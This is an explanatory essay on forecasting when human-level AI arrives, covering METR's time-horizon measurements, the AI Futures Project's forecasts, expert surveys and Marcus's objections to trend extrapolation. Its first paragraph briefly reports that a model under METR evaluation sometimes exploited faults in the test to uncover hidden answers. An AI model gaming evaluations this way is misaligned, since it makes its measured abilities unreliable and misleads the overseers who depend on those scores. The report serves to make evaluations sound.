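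Errors in the human completion times add to the problem. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's horizon also depended heavily on how evaluators scored cheating, because the model sometimes exploited faults in the test to uncover hidden answers.

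*how to game the metr plot* objected that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which the best models of 2025 had reached, and that companies could train for the published topics. One reply was that the trend covers six years and other collections of tasks also show exponential growth. That reply is fair for forecasting dates, because if every horizon estimate is 30% too high, a forecast that assumes a four-month doubling time is off by only about two months.

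A bigger concern is that the tasks are unrepresentative. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At a four-month doubling time, that gap equals about two years of progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

### The November update

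Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) released METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can do doubles every 3.6 months.

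The models did much worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI, which METR's staff then scored. The staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the failures.

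In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trend with records of work inside AI companies. On real tasks, he puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

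Part of the gap arises because METR's contractors start without knowing the project. A specialist who knows it might work up to ten times faster, which would make the same task count as shorter. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three- or fourfold. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for faulty tools and impossible requests, so the raw gap was larger. The slow growth matters most for forecasts, because a constant 33-fold gap would delay a given level of ability by only about 18 months at the current doubling time, but the delay is not fixed if the gap keeps widening.

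### From horizons to dates

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The forecasting model it released in December 2025 first extrapolates METR's horizon to the point where AI could replace all the programmers at an AI company. It then estimates how much this would speed up research and when AI could choose experiments as well as the best human researchers.

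The forecast depends on the target and on the shape of the curve. Extending the time horizon from a 40-hour work week to a 2,000-hour work year takes 5.6 doublings. That is about 20 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and about 40 if each takes seven. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 16 months. If doublings kept getting shorter at that rate, the horizon would pass every finite length within three years.

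Several of these inputs still depend on comparisons with people. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and the forecasters choose a target by considering how long human projects last. They also have to estimate where an AI's judgement about experiments falls within the range of human researchers. The argument for shrinking doubling times also relies on a comparison with people. Given enough time, people can carry on with projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched them at everything would have an unlimited horizon, which doubling at a constant rate would never produce. These comparisons concern what people can do and don't require an AI to work as a brain does.

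In November 2026 the project moved its dates earlier after a separate METR study, *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. *The Indian Express' How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that a composite of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

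Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump, at Claude Mythos, instead of a faster trend, but he thinks the unreleased models make a faster trend more likely.

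Kokotajlo responded that "the intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI, "will be happening in 2027 after all". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and disagreed with the project's higher estimate. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Cotra, who made the best-known brain-based forecast and now works at METR. She said that some evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, and called for far more and better evidence. Neither Kokotajlo nor Cotra bases these statements on comparisons with the brain.

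### Surveys, panels and prediction sites

Wider groups of forecasters mostly give later dates. In April and May 2026, FRI surveyed a panel of experts about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, June 2026) reported a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. For the experts, this implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

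AI Impacts, which runs the surveys by Grace and colleagues, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, down from 2060 in the previous year's survey. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2116. The two goals are similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that many answers depended heavily on the wording.

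In July 2026, the combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, compared with 2040 in October 2022. The system has to pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car. The forecast for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests, was 2028 in both 2022 and 2026.

| Forecasters | Asked | What has to happen | Median |
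|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Turing test, expert questions, programming and an Atari game | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey | late 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Turing test, expert questions, programming and a model car | 2032 |

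Each of these medians combines forecasts from people who may have reasoned quite differently, so it cannot show how much weight they gave to the brain. Not all of the medians cover the same thing as AI Futures, whose first milestones concern programming and AI research. Someone could expect AI research to be automated in 2028 and the last non-physical occupation to be automated much later, though a forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion would expect the gap to be short.

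### Marcus's objection to trends

Gary Marcus thinks extending such curves at all is a mistake. In an October 2025 talk, R&D World reports, he called scaling laws "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", which came to an end. He said Meta's Llama 4 fell off the curve and called GPT-5 "just okay". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued for methods that exploit more computation, later praised Marcus's case for the limits of language models.

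Marcus is right that no trend is guaranteed to continue. But Moore's law held for about half a century, and a trend that must end some day could still last until AI reaches human level.

His examples are also out of date. METR originally measured GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, the longest of any model until then. Astra's horizon of a work week is more than ten times as long. Some trend forecasts have been too cautious. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast, based on data up to April 2026, that models answering without a chain of thought could have a time horizon of more than seven minutes by 2028. It estimates that Astra's horizon under that condition is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

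Marcus's second argument is about the mind. He holds that the mind has parts that work in different ways, while a language model does only one of the things a mind does, predicting sequences. METR's results on judgement fit this view, but they also fit the simpler explanation that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and nobody has a program that can check whether a research idea is good. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to find a way to train judgement and see whether models still failed.

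### What each kind of evidence leaves out

Benchmark trends measure performance directly and show how fast it is improving, which brain comparisons do not. But a benchmark stops showing progress once models score near the maximum. The questions used to measure thinking without a chain of thought are close to that point, and ARC-AGI-3 came close within six months of its release. Benchmarks also favour work that is easy to score, so a fast rise in scores may reflect the choice of tasks.

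A trend also cannot show whether a missing ability will stop it. METR explains that growth that will level off looks exponential at first, and that small differences in the early data imply very different ceilings. The time horizons measured so far could look much the same whether or not language models will stall because they lack an ability such as learning on the job.

Comparisons with people suggest which ability models might be missing. A forecaster who knows that models store no lasting memories has a specific reason to doubt that benchmark trends will continue, which is better than the general reason that trends end. But she can't estimate how quickly models will gain this ability, because the scores for memory storage show no trend to extrapolate.

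Suppose a forecaster uses benchmark trends to spread her probability for the arrival of human-level AI evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2036, with a median at the start of 2032. She then decides there is a 30% chance that a missing ability will delay it past 2036. If she spreads the remaining 70% evenly over the same ten years, her median moves to early 2034. That is only about two years later, but 30% of her probability now falls after 2036, and she can't estimate from the comparison with people how long after.

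A forecaster could do better if someone built a test of the missing ability and gave it to successive generations of models. METR's judgement tasks are a start, but they have so far produced only one measurement, and estimating a rate of progress takes at least two.
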